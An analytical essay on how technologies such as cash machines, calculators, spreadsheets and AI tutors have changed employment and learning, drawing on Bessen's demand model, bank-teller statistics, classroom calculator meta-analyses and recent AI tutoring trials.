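An industry can cross the break-even point over time. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. But Bessen found that textiles, steel and car-making had each spent more decades gaining jobs than losing them, and that productivity also rose quickly while jobs were growing. Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, while Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour.

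His explanation goes back to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that people value the same good differently for different uses. If stone is expensive, people buy it only where no other material works. As it gets cheaper, they use it in place of brick, and then to pave roads. Similarly, people will pay a lot for a first set of clothes but buy curtains only when cloth is cheap.

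Suppose a town has 100 possible uses for a bolt of cloth, worth $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $100, and people buy a bolt for every use worth more than the price. At $80 they buy 20 bolts. If weavers become more productive and the price falls by a tenth, to $72, they buy 28, which is 40 per cent more. Once the price has fallen to $20, people already buy 80 bolts, and another cut of a tenth, to $18, sells only two more. If labour is the whole cost, the same productivity gain raises employment by 26 per cent in the first case and lowers it by about 8 per cent in the second.

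Bessen fitted a model of this kind to about a century or more of data for each industry, and he calls the resulting elasticities very rough. The last column applies his rule to these estimates.

| Industry | Year | Elasticity | Change in jobs when output per worker rises 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 1810 | 2.13 | +1.1% |
| Cotton | 1995 | 0.02 | −1.0% |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | +2.5% |
| Steel | 1982 | 0.16 | −0.8% |
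| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | +5.8% |
| Cars | 2007 | 0.15 | −0.9% |

Other economists explain the rise and fall of manufacturing by pointing to rising incomes. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share on necessities such as clothing. Bessen replies that cloth was also a necessity in the nineteenth century, when sales were soaring. He also thinks prices changed far too much to ignore. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per head rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold. Bessen's predictions of employment allow for imports, but actual employment still fell below them in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995. He attributes these shortfalls to globalization.

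Under this rule, the same AI tool could add jobs in a service that many people want but can't afford, and cut jobs in one whose customers already have about as much as they need. Bessen limited his forecast to ten or twenty years. He wrote that demand for financial or health services may respond strongly now, but that if AI makes them much cheaper, those markets could become saturated, as the cloth market did.

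### The step that remains

A tool that takes over most of a job can make the rest of it more valuable. Suppose a report takes ten hours, eight to collect figures and two to decide what they mean. If a program does the collecting, a worker who finished four reports in a forty-hour week can now finish twenty. Producing more reports now requires more hours of judgement, and each of those hours yields five times as many reports as an hour of work did before.

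Autor makes a similar point about reliability, using a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a product is worth something only if every step goes right. If a $1,000 product needs ten steps, and nine of them each go right 90 per cent of the time, all nine succeed only 39 per cent of the time. Raising a worker's reliability on the tenth step from 90 to 99 per cent then adds about $35 to the product's expected value. If machines bring the other nine steps up to 99 per cent, the same improvement by the worker adds about $82.

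The worker doesn't necessarily receive the $82. Autor gives two reasons why pay might not rise. A person may only be able to do the part that the machine took over, like a labourer who is expert with a shovel but can't drive an excavator. Or plenty of people may be able to do the remaining step. When house prices rise, for instance, estate agents earn more per sale, but one study found that so many newcomers entered the trade that average earnings did not rise.

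Crowding of this kind could happen across a whole economy. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) extends the task model to machines that improve as they gather data. Better machines raise wages, but they also crowd workers into the shrinking set of tasks that machines have not taken over, which lowers wages. If the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the two effects eventually cancel and wages stop growing. If they are easy to substitute, automation can stop before machines take over every task, and wages keep rising.

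The effect of cheaper AI also depends on how easily it can replace people. Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulated a 1 per cent fall in the price of AI in an economy resembling those of Latin America. When AI could readily replace formal workers, demand for them fell and more of them moved into informal work, but when it complemented them, formal employment and wages rose.

A bottleneck is only worth something while a person is needed there. Bank tellers have been on both sides of this.

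### Cash machines and bank tellers

American banks began installing cash machines at the end of the 1960s. The machines took over tellers' most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits, and the number of machines grew from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. In June 2011 President Barack Obama cited them as an example of businesses managing with fewer workers. The economist Timothy Taylor quotes the remark on his blog, Conversable Economist, and admits that he would also have guessed that teller numbers had fallen.

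According to Autor, the number of bank tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although they made up a smaller share of a larger workforce. His data came from Bessen, who had compiled them from scattered sources. People who argue that automation creates jobs now often cite Bessen's explanation.

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives two reasons why cash machines did not reduce the number of bank tellers. First, the machines made branches cheaper to run by cutting the number of tellers an average city branch needed from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks competing for customers responded by opening more branches, and the number in cities rose by 43 per cent. Second, tellers' remaining work became more valuable, as they spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them loans and other services.

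The popular story is stronger than the figures support. When the number of tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13, banks needed 54 per cent more branches to employ as many tellers as before. They opened 43 per cent more. These changes alone would mean about 7 per cent fewer tellers in cities, so the new branches offset most of the loss of teller jobs but did not increase their number.

Cash machines were not the only reason for the new branches. Taylor and Autor both point out that governments were relaxing the rules on where banks could open branches in the same period, so banks might have opened many of them anyway. The machines also saved only part of the cost of each branch. The Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology* notes that serving a customer at the counter cost a bank back-office wages and the upkeep of the premises as well as the teller's pay. A large saving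 in tellers' time therefore made a smaller difference to the total, as in the example where labour is 60 per cent of cost.

Autor warned in 2015 that the tellers' case should not be taken as typical. It turned out not to be typical even of tellers.

### After 2010

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* counts 526,750 tellers. The number rose to 607,960 in the May 2007 edition, the highest of these official counts, then fell to 544,150 in May 2011 and 423,570 in May 2020. The Bureau's *Tellers*, updated in August 2026, gives 339,200 for 2025 and projects 294,500 for 2035.

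The writer David Oks attributes the fall to mobile banking, which lets customers pay in a cheque or move money on a phone. He uses a narrower official series that covers only full-time tellers, *Employed full time*, from FRED, the Federal Reserve's economic data service. The number of full-time tellers fell 52 per cent, from a peak of 342,000 in 2007 to 163,000 in 2023, then recovered slightly to 183,000 in 2025.

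The bureau's economists largely agree with his explanation. They write that people who bank online visit branches less, so banks close them. They also expect newer cash machines, which can issue debit cards and detect forged notes, to reduce the number of tellers in each remaining branch. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, reports that the share of customers who named the branch as their main way of banking fell from 36 per cent in 2007 to 9 per cent in 2025. He attributes this partly to phones and partly to an American law of 2000 that gave electronic signatures the same standing as ink ones.

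Teller numbers fell by about 10 per cent between May 2007 and May 2011, when few people yet banked by phone, so mobile banking probably does not explain the beginning of the fall. The financial crisis of 2008 and the number of branches that banks had already opened are likelier causes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics noted in the 2012 edition of *Tellers* that some areas had "an abundance of banks". As with cloth, the most useful branches may have opened first, with each further one adding less.

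Cash machines and phones had different effects on tellers. Cash machines did part of the teller's work, but customers still came to the branch for the rest, so banks had a reason to open more branches once each was cheaper to run. Phones left many customers with no reason to visit a branch at all. Tellers still limited how much a branch could do, but the bank's work no longer had to go through them. In Bessen's terms, this is closer to what happened to telegraph operators, whose service people stopped needing, than to automation of the teller's tasks.

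Median pay for the remaining tellers rose from 71 per cent of the median for all American workers in 2010 to 78 per cent in 2020 and 84 per cent in 2025. One would expect this if machines and phones took the simple transactions and left the harder ones. Accounting clerks' wages also rose as their numbers fell. But general pay rises at the bottom of the labour market could have had the same effect on tellers' pay, so the increase does not prove that their work became more skilled.

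Whether teller employment rose or fell depends on the end year chosen. The table measures the change from Autor's figure of 500,000 tellers in 1980. The counts come from different surveys, so differences of a few per cent mean little.

| Last year of the series | Tellers | Change since 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 608,000 | +22% |
| 2010 | 560,000 | +12% |
| 2020 | 432,500 | −14% |
| 2025 | 339,200 | −32% |

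Thirty years of cash machines had not reduced the number of bank tellers by 2010, but that did not mean tellers were safe from technology or that the next machine would have the same effect. Teller jobs disappeared mainly after customers stopped coming to branches, so someone who compares only 1980 and 2025 could wrongly blame cash machines for the losses.

Schickling points out that the cash machine was little threat to a teller in mid-career in the 1980s, who could have worked until retirement before the decline began. Banks could also reduce the number of tellers without dismissals, by not replacing some of those who leave. The bureau expects the total to shrink by about 4,500 a year up to 2035, with about 26,800 openings a year, all of them to replace people who leave.

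Schickling, an economist at the investment company Vanguard, uses the case to argue that AI is still in its "ATM phase", automating particular tasks. He writes that large job losses would require something more like mobile banking, where firms reorganise the work around the technology. This reasonably describes what happened to tellers, but the phases are much easier to tell apart afterwards. In 2012 the bureau's forecasters expected mobile banking to reduce demand for tellers, but they still forecast 567,300 tellers for 2020, up 1 per cent on 2010. The bureau later counted 432,500 for 2020.

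## Calculators and the skills people stop practising

Bank tellers still served customers after they stopped counting cash, but some workers have had no other task to do. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, usually for astronomers or the armed forces. Electronic machines took over that work within about twenty years of the Second World War.

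### When computers were people

The historian Grier (2001), in *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age*, traces the occupation of human computer back to 1758. The French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut had a model of the orbit of Halley's comet that required a very long series of calculations to solve. He recruited two friends, and they worked together at a table in the Luxembourg Palace for nearly five months. Their forecast of the comet's closest approach to the sun was off by 31 days.

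A few decades later Gaspard de Prony, a civil engineer, had to produce nineteen volumes of mathematical tables for the French revolutionary government. He borrowed Adam Smith's idea of the division of labour. A few mathematicians broke the work down into additions and subtractions, and about eighty other people did the sums. Most had been servants of the aristocracy and knew only basic arithmetic. The job still took nearly six years.

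Such small steps let Prony hire people with little schooling, and a machine could follow them too. In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage designed a geared machine, the Difference Engine, and claimed that it would have cut Prony's staff from 96 to 12. He never finished a full version, so observatories and armies went on hiring people to calculate. The Royal Observatory at Greenwich used boys and young men aged 13 to 20, and the Harvard Observatory began hiring young women in 1876. In 1940 the Mathematical Tables Project, an American relief scheme for the unemployed, still had more than 300 human computers, half of them working with pencil and paper, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Before computers, there were these humans*. The agency that paid for it insisted on labour-intensive methods to employ as many people as possible.

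During the Second World War, nearly 200 young women calculated the paths of shells for the US Army. *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) recounts how ENIAC, the first American electronic computer, automated their work, and how the project picked six of them to program it. Their training suited them well to this new task, but at first it employed only about 3 per cent of them.

In the early 1950s two of the largest remaining groups of human computers finished electronic machines of their own. Grier reports that their members took other jobs, such as operating the machines or checking programs by redoing the calculations. The MIT scientist Philip Morse argued that human computers still had plenty to do, and in 1954 he organised a large conference for them. The conference led to a handbook of mathematical functions that sold well for nearly 35 years, but the occupation did not recover,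 and by the 1960s machines did nearly all the work.

The end of the war also contributed to the decline of human computers, since the war had created much of the demand for them and most of the wartime groups had broken up well before 1952. But peace does not explain why the occupation never came back, because governments and firms went on to buy far more calculation than before. This growth did not help people who only added and subtracted, because the machines did their whole job and left no other tasks to complement. Elevator operators were in much the same position.

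Human computers with broader jobs did better. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) describes the women who did this work at the Langley aeronautical laboratory in Virginia, which later became part of NASA. The first five started in 1935, and by 1946 the laboratory had trained about 400. Most had a degree. They read pressure measurements off photographic film from wind-tunnel tests, ran the calculations and plotted the results. Some devised new methods, edited handbooks or wrote research reports with the engineers. A junior computer earned $1,440 a year in the 1940s, while men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers on $2,600.

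When electronic computers reached Langley, the women who had done its calculations took on the programming. Dorothy Vaughan had led the laboratory's segregated group of black women computers since 1949. NASA closed that office in 1958 because it was abolishing segregated facilities, and Vaughan and many of her staff moved to a new division for electronic computing, where she became an expert in FORTRAN. Learning the new tool kept her in work until she retired in 1971, but it did not restore her rank. NASA's *Dorothy Vaughan* (2016) records that she sought another management post and never got one. Christine Darden, hired as a computer in 1967, grew frustrated after five years without promotion. She moved into research on sonic booms and eventually became an engineer with a doctorate.

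These are the careers historians can trace, and they were probably better than average. Most people in the large computing offices were high school graduates who needed work, according to Shell-Gellasch's (2006) review of Grier's *When Computers Were Human*. Few left any record of their lives, and nobody seems to have counted where they went next.

### The slide rule

Engineers were also glad to give up much of their arithmetic. A 1942 report at Langley found that the women employed there as computers did more calculating in a morning than an engineer working alone could finish in a day, which freed the engineers for other parts of their projects. The engineers used slide rules for the sums they still did themselves.

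A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths. Each number is marked at a distance from the end of the scale proportional to its logarithm. Since log 2 + log 3 = log 6, a length of "2" followed by a length of "3" ends at the mark for 6. The user can read about three digits of the answer. The scale doesn't show where the decimal point goes, because 2 × 3 and 20 × 300 look the same on it, so users had to estimate the rough size of the answer in their heads.

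In 1972 Hewlett-Packard released the HP-35, a scientific calculator that fitted in a shirt pocket. It cost $395, and the Computer History Museum's *Power in Your Pocket* puts first-year sales at more than 100,000. One early buyer, a professor named Trytten who earned about $15,000 a year, told his wife that he didn't care what it cost, and he recalled in The Seattle Times' *Slip Slidin' Away* (1996) that it had been "like an epiphany". Texas Instruments soon sold a rival for less than half the price. On 13 June 1976 it launched the TI-30 at $24.95, less than a comparable slide rule, and the International Slide Rule Museum dates the end of the slide rule to that day.

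Manufacturers quickly stopped making slide rules. Keuffel & Esser, the oldest and largest American manufacturer, made its last one on 11 July 1976 and gave it to the Smithsonian. Its rival Pickett stopped a month later. The German makers Faber-Castell, Aristo and Nestler had all stopped by 1978, according to Following the Rules' *Years 1970-1979*. Some firms tried to move into calculators, and one sold a slide rule with a small calculator attached.

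Engineers stopped practising the slide rule but kept their occupation, because multiplying numbers was only one step in designing a bridge or an engine. Few people seem to think that losing the skill did much harm. Teachers, however, set sums to teach pupils how to do them, not to get the answers, so a machine that supplies correct answers can hinder a pupil even though it helps an engineer.

### Calculators in the classroom

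In the 1970s, some teachers feared that calculators would make written arithmetic obsolete and leave children unable to count when the batteries ran out. In a mid-1970s survey by the magazine *Mathematics Teacher*, 72 per cent of respondents, mostly teachers and mathematicians, opposed giving calculators to seventh graders, aged about twelve. *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator*, an opinion article in Scientific American, cites the survey as a warning to people who now worry about chatbots.

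Reformers hoped that calculators would spare pupils tedious work and leave more time for solving problems. Some of this hope had commercial backing. Rockwell International, which sold calculators, sponsored the symposium that opens MCATA's *Calculators in the Classroom* (1977), a collection for mathematics teachers in Alberta, Canada. In April 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the main American association, recommended that schools take "full advantage" of calculators and computers at all grade levels. *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981) reported that schools were still resisting.

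The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) went further in 1989, when it advised schools to give less weight to written computation. By 2000 every state except California and Massachusetts had modelled its standards on the council's, according to Brookings' *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps*. Professional mathematicians and parents' groups objected, arguing that children grasp the structure of mathematics by mastering procedures such as long division. In a 1999 debate published by the council, one contributor proposed going further, with calculators from kindergarten on and mental arithmetic in place of most written sums.

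By then researchers had run many experiments. Typically, two groups of pupils studied the same material, one with calculators and one without, and then took a test. A meta-analysis combines such experiments by turning each result into an effect size. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. With an effect size of 0.2, the average pupil in the calculator group would score higher than about 58 per cent of the other group.

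*Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 529 effect sizes from 79 reports written between 1969 and 1982, most of them doctoral dissertations. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the results in a 1986 article, which is the version people usually cite. The effects of calculator use varied with pupils' ability and with whether they could use the calculator in the test.

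| Pupils | Calculators in lessons but not in the test | Calculators in lessons and in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | No gain | Better at computation and problem solving |
| Average ability | Better at both, except in Grade 4 | Better at both |
| High ability | No gain | No gain in computation, moderate gain in problem solving |

The column for tests with calculators shows what a pupil and a machine can do together, which is what an employer would care about, while the column for tests without them shows what the pupil has learned. Low-ability pupils did better with the calculator but neither better nor worse without it, so it raised their performance without changing their skill. Opponents had feared that it would lower their skill.

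The exception was Grade 4, when pupils are nine or ten, where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. Hembree also found that pupils who used calculators had a better attitude to mathematics at every grade and ability level, and thought better of their own ability. He found no effect on their grasp of mathematical concepts.

Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis covered 54 studies. Pupils' skills improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but calculators did not hold pupils back. These findings are reassuring for older pupils but are much weaker evidence about young ones, because fewer than a fifth of the studies included anyone in Grade 4 or below. Schools teach basic arithmetic in those years, as Brookings (2016) points out.

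Cavanagh (2008), in *Use of Calculators*, reports a later experiment with younger children. Elementary pupils who already understood multiplication well did no better or worse after using calculators, while those who struggled with it did worse. So skipping practice hurt the pupils who needed it most. The cognitive scientist Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, similarly argues that an adult who can add loses nothing by using a calculator, but a child who has not yet learned to add may use one to avoid learning.

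This suggests that calculators do harm when pupils are supposed to be learning arithmetic, and little or none when arithmetic is just a step towards something else, which would explain most of the results. A fifteen-year-old learning algebra has already practised division for years, unlike a nine-year-old. The explanation fits the Grade 4 results and the multiplication experiment, though Hembree's data cannot establish that it is why Grade 4 differed.

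Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *The calculator analogy* (2026), reviewed this research to see what it implies for chatbots. They conclude that calculators generally maintained or modestly improved learning, with no "global skill erosion" across grades or ability levels. That summarises the averages fairly but leaves out the Grade 4 result. They also stress that gains were larger where the curriculum had been redesigned around calculators than where pupils used them only for drills or for checking answers.

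### One stage or three

Voinea and colleagues divide the use of a tool like a calculator into three stages. The pupil enters something, the tool transforms it, and the pupil interprets and checks the result. A calculator does only the middle stage. When friends split a restaurant bill, it can add and divide, but someone has to choose which numbers to add, know why to divide rather than subtract, and judge whether the answer makes sense.

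A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can do all three. A student can ask it to suggest an essay topic, work out the argument, write the text and explain why the conclusion follows. Students could always get other people to do their thinking, but now a single tool can do the whole job.

Chatbots differ from calculators in two further ways that make it harder for students to keep up their skills. A calculator gives a number that the student still has to interpret, while a chatbot's answer is fluent and looks finished. A calculator's answer is also right if the inputs are right, but a chatbot can answer a sensible question with something persuasive and false, so the student has to check more and may lack the knowledge to do it.

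Sam Altman, who makes the comparison himself, has said that schools adapted to calculators by changing what they tested, and that AI is a more extreme case with more extreme benefits. Schools could adapt because calculators did only part of the work, so examiners could ask questions where the hard part was setting up the sum. It is difficult to do the same with a take-home essay when a chatbot can do every stage. Schools can still change the conditions, for example by holding the exam in a room without computers.

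Rodriguez Louro makes five objections to the analogy, and the one about autonomy bears most directly on learning. She warns that generative AI could become an "autocomplete for life", and that people who hand over their thinking to it reason less well on their own. By contrast, she says calculators did not challenge people's ability to think critically.

An astronomer's blog post, *The Calculator Moment* (2025), replies that calculators do undermine autonomy, since they are meant to spare people tedious work. Its author thinks the analogy is about life before and after the tool, not how the tool works. On that reading, a device has its "calculator moment" when it becomes cheap, easy to use, widely available and accurate enough to rely on, and language models have reached that point or are close to it. The post recommends teaching children the basics first, introducing the tool slowly and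 under supervision, and banning it from some exams.

This policy fits the evidence on calculators fairly well, including the Grade 4 result. But the post's own condition that such a tool must make it obvious when it is not working counts against its case. A calculator with a flat battery shows a blank screen, whereas a chatbot's mistaken paragraph looks like any other it writes. Models have improved a great deal since 2025 and make fewer mistakes, but a rare error that looks correct may be harder to catch than a common one.

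The Scientific American article gives a more hopeful defence. It says that mathematics teaching did not collapse and that calculators led teachers to rethink what they taught. It also says that high school students now use and understand graphing calculators better than engineering undergraduates did a generation ago, though it cites no measurements. Even if that is right, it applies to a tool that left pupils to frame the problem and interpret the result. Experiments are needed to show whether pupils learn as well from a tool that can do those things too.

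### Experiments with AI

Voinea and colleagues cite four meta-analyses, which found moderate to large average gains in achievement among students using language models. Most of the underlying experiments lasted only weeks and did not retest the students later. As with calculators, students who have the tool during the test may score higher without having learned more.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two, described in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). It involved nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey, with whole classes assigned at random to one of three conditions. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or computers. During practice, one group had only their textbooks and notes. Another had a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT,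 built on the model GPT-4. A third had a tutor built on the same model, which was given the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions from teachers to give hints without giving away the answer.

| Condition | Score in practice, compared with books only | Score in the exam, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% higher | About the same |

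The practice scores alone made the chatbot look like an excellent teaching aid, but the researchers think pupils used it as a crutch. The pupils in that group did not believe they had learned less, so they could not have corrected the problem themselves.

In the comparable condition, Hembree's average pupils had come out slightly ahead. The difference fits the account of the three stages. High school pupils who used a calculator still had to work out how to solve the problem, which was the point of the lesson. The ordinary chatbot solved it for them. The tutor gave hints and left that work to the pupils, and the harm mostly disappeared. The tutor helped pupils in practice, but they did no better in the exam than pupils who used the textbook.

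GPT-4 gave the right answer to these problems only about half the time. Models now do far better on school mathematics, so the same trial today would probably produce even higher practice scores. The effect on exam scores is less clear, because correct explanations might teach more than faulty ones, but a more reliable chatbot might also give pupils less reason to think.

Trials published in 2026 disagree on whether AI tutors help. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports a randomised trial of the company's own Gemini model as a mathematics tutor. Teachers led the sessions for eight weeks, and scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. That would put the average pupil with the tutor ahead of about 60 per cent of those without it. The strongest pupils gained the most.

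In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues tested a tutor in the courses of 30 instructors at a US university. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would put the average student with access behind about 64 per cent of those without. The effect is larger than the one in Sierra Leone and in the opposite direction.

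The two trials differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other. The pupils in Sierra Leone used the tutor with a teacher in charge, while the university study measured the effect of having access to a tutor. The trials also differed in subject, students' ages and the help students would have had otherwise. The experience with calculators suggests that the teacher matters a good deal, but nobody has varied the teacher's role alone. Final grades are also a rougher measure than Bastani's exam, since they can include homework as well as tests.

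Access does not guarantee use, either. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found small gains from Khan Academy's online lessons with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were similar to those from the lessons alone, and the pupils seldom used the tutor.

None of these results shows whether a skill lasts. In 2003 Ellington called for more research on how much mathematics pupils retained after the lessons with calculators ended. Bastani's exam came at the end of the same session as the practice, so it could measure whether pupils had learned the method that day, but not whether they kept the skill after they stopped using it.

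## Spreadsheets, bookkeepers and accountants

The pocket calculator did little to speed up the slowest part of an accountant's work, which was redoing a sheet when a figure such as the interest rate changed. Don Jackson, the Cincinnati accountant who cut a 20-hour job to 15 minutes with a spreadsheet program, was already using a calculator. Levy (1984) describes how he worked before he had the program. A client would come in to plan a billing procedure at an interest rate of, say, 15 per cent, and Jackson would fill in a paper sheet in light pencil. When the client then asked what happened at 18 per cent, Jackson had to redo the whole sheet with the calculator, and one of his employees checked the answers.

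Each sum took seconds, but there were many of them and they depended on one another. In a modest budget with twenty kinds of expense in rows and twelve months in columns, a rent increase changes twelve rent figures, twelve monthly totals, the rent's total for the year and the grand total. That is 26 figures to erase and rewrite, and the results of one sheet often went into a larger one. Allen Sneider, the Boston accountant who became VisiCalc's first registered owner, could spend a day on a single change, Goldstein reports in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*. Some spreadsheets were several sheets of paper taped together, and according to WUSF's *Episode 606* (2017), their calculations could take days.

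### Asking "what if"

VisiCalc recalculated in seconds what had taken Sneider a day, and people then wanted far more recalculations. Archie Barrett, who worked on military budgets for a committee of Congress, told Levy that he used to have barely enough time to do the totals. With a spreadsheet he could ask what would happen if the government ordered fewer tanks, or more. Dick York, a property investor in California, modelled a lease under which he would pay a monthly rent plus a share of his profits. He found a point at which agreeing to a higher rent would reduce his total payments, but his landlord had no spreadsheet and did not know this.

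Accountants could sell answers of this kind. One of Sneider's clients wanted to know whether to pay $12 million for a factory that made artificial turf, and the two of them built a model that showed the effect of adding a production line, raising wages or changing the mortgage rate. The client decided against the factory and went into business buying and selling spreadsheet templates, a trade that had not existed a few years earlier. Other people used spreadsheets for work that accountants had never done. According to Goldstein, doctors used them to calculate anaesthesia, and a casino used one to decide where to put its slot machines.

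Some early spreadsheet users kept the time they saved for themselves, which could last only until clients learned how long the work took. A product planner at Lotus told Levy about an accountant who finished a rush job in an hour or two, left it on his desk for two days, then sent it off and received great praise for working overtime.

### How people urged others to adopt

Dan Fylstra, an editor at the computer magazine *Byte*, had a firm that sold VisiCalc. Power records that the firm placed a teaser advertisement in *Byte* in May 1979, before the program was on sale. In 1982 another magazine listed eighteen spreadsheet programs. Lotus, the maker of 1-2-3, took in $53 million in 1983, its first year of operations, and $156 million in 1984. The makers of Twin, an imitation of 1-2-3, promised that it "offers you so much more, for so much less".

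The trade press also suggested that owning the program was not enough. In July 1984, "Power Spreadsheeting", an article in *Personal Computing*, warned of "arrested spreadsheet development" and urged readers to "think like a spreadsheet". Harvard Business School, where teachers had told Dan Bricklin he was wasting his time, now required every student to be proficient with spreadsheets. Mitch Kapor, the head of Lotus, compared the spreadsheet's effect on business to that of the transcontinental railroad on the American West.

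In the examples that Levy and Power preserve, spreadsheet marketing mostly promised an advantage and carried little threat of unemployment. It was aimed at managers, professionals and business owners rather than the clerks who did the sums. How-to manuals often taught the program with a chart of each salesperson's weekly sales, and Levy observed that a few more keystrokes would identify the worst performers if a company wanted to make cuts.

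Levy's main worry was that people would trust the results too much. Whoever filled in a paper sheet knew where each number came from, but an electronic one displayed the results and hid the formulas. Levy gives the example of a widget company that is thinking of raising its price by 5 per cent. If a study shows that sales would then fall by 6 per cent, revenue would drop by about 1.3 per cent. If someone who wants a loan for the company types in a 1 per cent fall instead, the spreadsheet shows revenue rising by about 4 per cent, and the two printouts look equally authoritative. Kapor knew of a venture capital firm that assumed people manipulated their spreadsheets and kept its own model to correct for it.

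Honest mistakes were costly too. In August 1984 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Texas oil and gas company had fired several executives after spreadsheet errors cost it millions of dollars on an acquisition. Much later, according to the BBC, JP Morgan lost $6 billion partly because a formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risks look half as big as they were. Spreadsheets thus saved a great deal of arithmetic and increased the value of people who could tell whether a model made sense.

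### 400,000 fewer clerks, 600,000 more accountants

Accounts of this story now usually include two figures. The BBC article reports that the United States has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980, VisiCalc's first full year on sale, and 600,000 more accountants. It credits both to the podcast of Planet Money, the American public radio team Goldstein worked for, which first ran its episode on spreadsheets in 2015. Goldstein's short radio version gives neither.

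The figure for clerks is about right. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) uses census data in which the number of bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks fell by 510,000, from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018. A yearly survey series on FRED covers the years since 2000, but only for full-time employees.

| Clerks counted | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1980–2018 (Autor and Thompson) | 1,620,000 | 1,110,000 | −510,000 |
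| Full-time, 2000–2019 (FRED) | 1,112,000 | 657,000 | −455,000 |
| Full-time, 2019–2025 (FRED) | 657,000 | 890,000 | +233,000 |

The census figure for clerks in 1980 cannot be validly compared with the later counts from 2023 and 2025, because the sources count different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* gives 1,663,800 jobs in 2023, which would imply a rise of 3 per cent since 1980. Using the full-time count for 2025 instead would imply a fall of 45 per cent.

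According to Fortune (2022), the number of employed accountants and auditors in 2021 was 17 per cent below its 2019 peak. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* gives a loss of 340,000 over five years, which left 1.6 million. That loss is more than half of the widely cited gain of 600,000. Since 2019, the number of accountants has fallen and the number of full-time clerks has risen, reversing both earlier trends. The size of the clerks' recovery is uncertain, since the survey count jumped by 112,000 between 2024 and 2025 alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expected the number of clerk jobs to fall by 83,900 between 2023 and 2033.

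Accountants became scarce because fewer students chose accounting. Fortune reports that companies were trying to hire as many accountants as before. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter found that accounting's share of American undergraduate business degrees fell from 22 per cent in 1990 to 14 per cent in 2021, while finance's share rose from 10 to 16 per cent. The UCLA article suggests that time-saving software may have contributed to the shortage. If so, software had opposite effects on the number of accountants in different decades.

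### Why the figures do not isolate the spreadsheet

We cannot determine what would have happened without the spreadsheet by comparing the numbers of bookkeepers and accountants at two dates. The American economy grew a great deal over those decades, and a larger economy needs more accountants with or without spreadsheets. New tax and reporting rules also create work for them.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in clerks' jobs to the spreadsheet. The number of full-time clerks fell by 433,000 between 2000 and 2018. If the two series in the table are roughly comparable, most of the fall since 1980 came after 2000, when VisiCalc was twenty years old and spreadsheets were already common in offices. The spreadsheet could have had a delayed effect, but later tools, such as accounting packages that record each transaction automatically, are at least as plausible a cause. Firms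 also moved some routine office work abroad.

The numbers don't establish the BBC article's claim that these programs put hundreds of thousands of clerks out of work. A fall of 400,000 over 35 years is about 11,000 a year, which employers could have managed largely by not replacing people who left. The figures also don't show whether clerks became accountants. The bureau lists some college but no degree as the usual schooling for a clerk, while accountants usually have a degree, so most of the 600,000 new jobs probably went to people who had not been clerks.

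### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Autor and Thompson offer an explanation of why computers can shrink one clerical occupation and expand another. They ask which of an occupation's tasks a machine can do, whereas economists had mostly asked how many. Their central idea is **expertise**, meaning scarce skill that a task requires.

In Autor and Thompson's model, someone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one, but not the other way round. Every job also contains some generic tasks that need no special skill, such as greeting customers or boxing light items, and the model assumes that machines never take these over. Workers have to do every task in their job that machines do not. They give the example of professionals who file their own travel expenses, a simple chore that is hard to hand over because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

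Automation climbs the ladder from the bottom. The model numbers each occupation by its hardest task, φ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The occupation has φ worth of expert tasks and θ(1 − φ) worth of generic ones, where θ is a constant above 1. If machines can do everything up to level I, they do this share of the job:

share done by machines = min(φ, I) ÷ (φ + θ(1 − φ))

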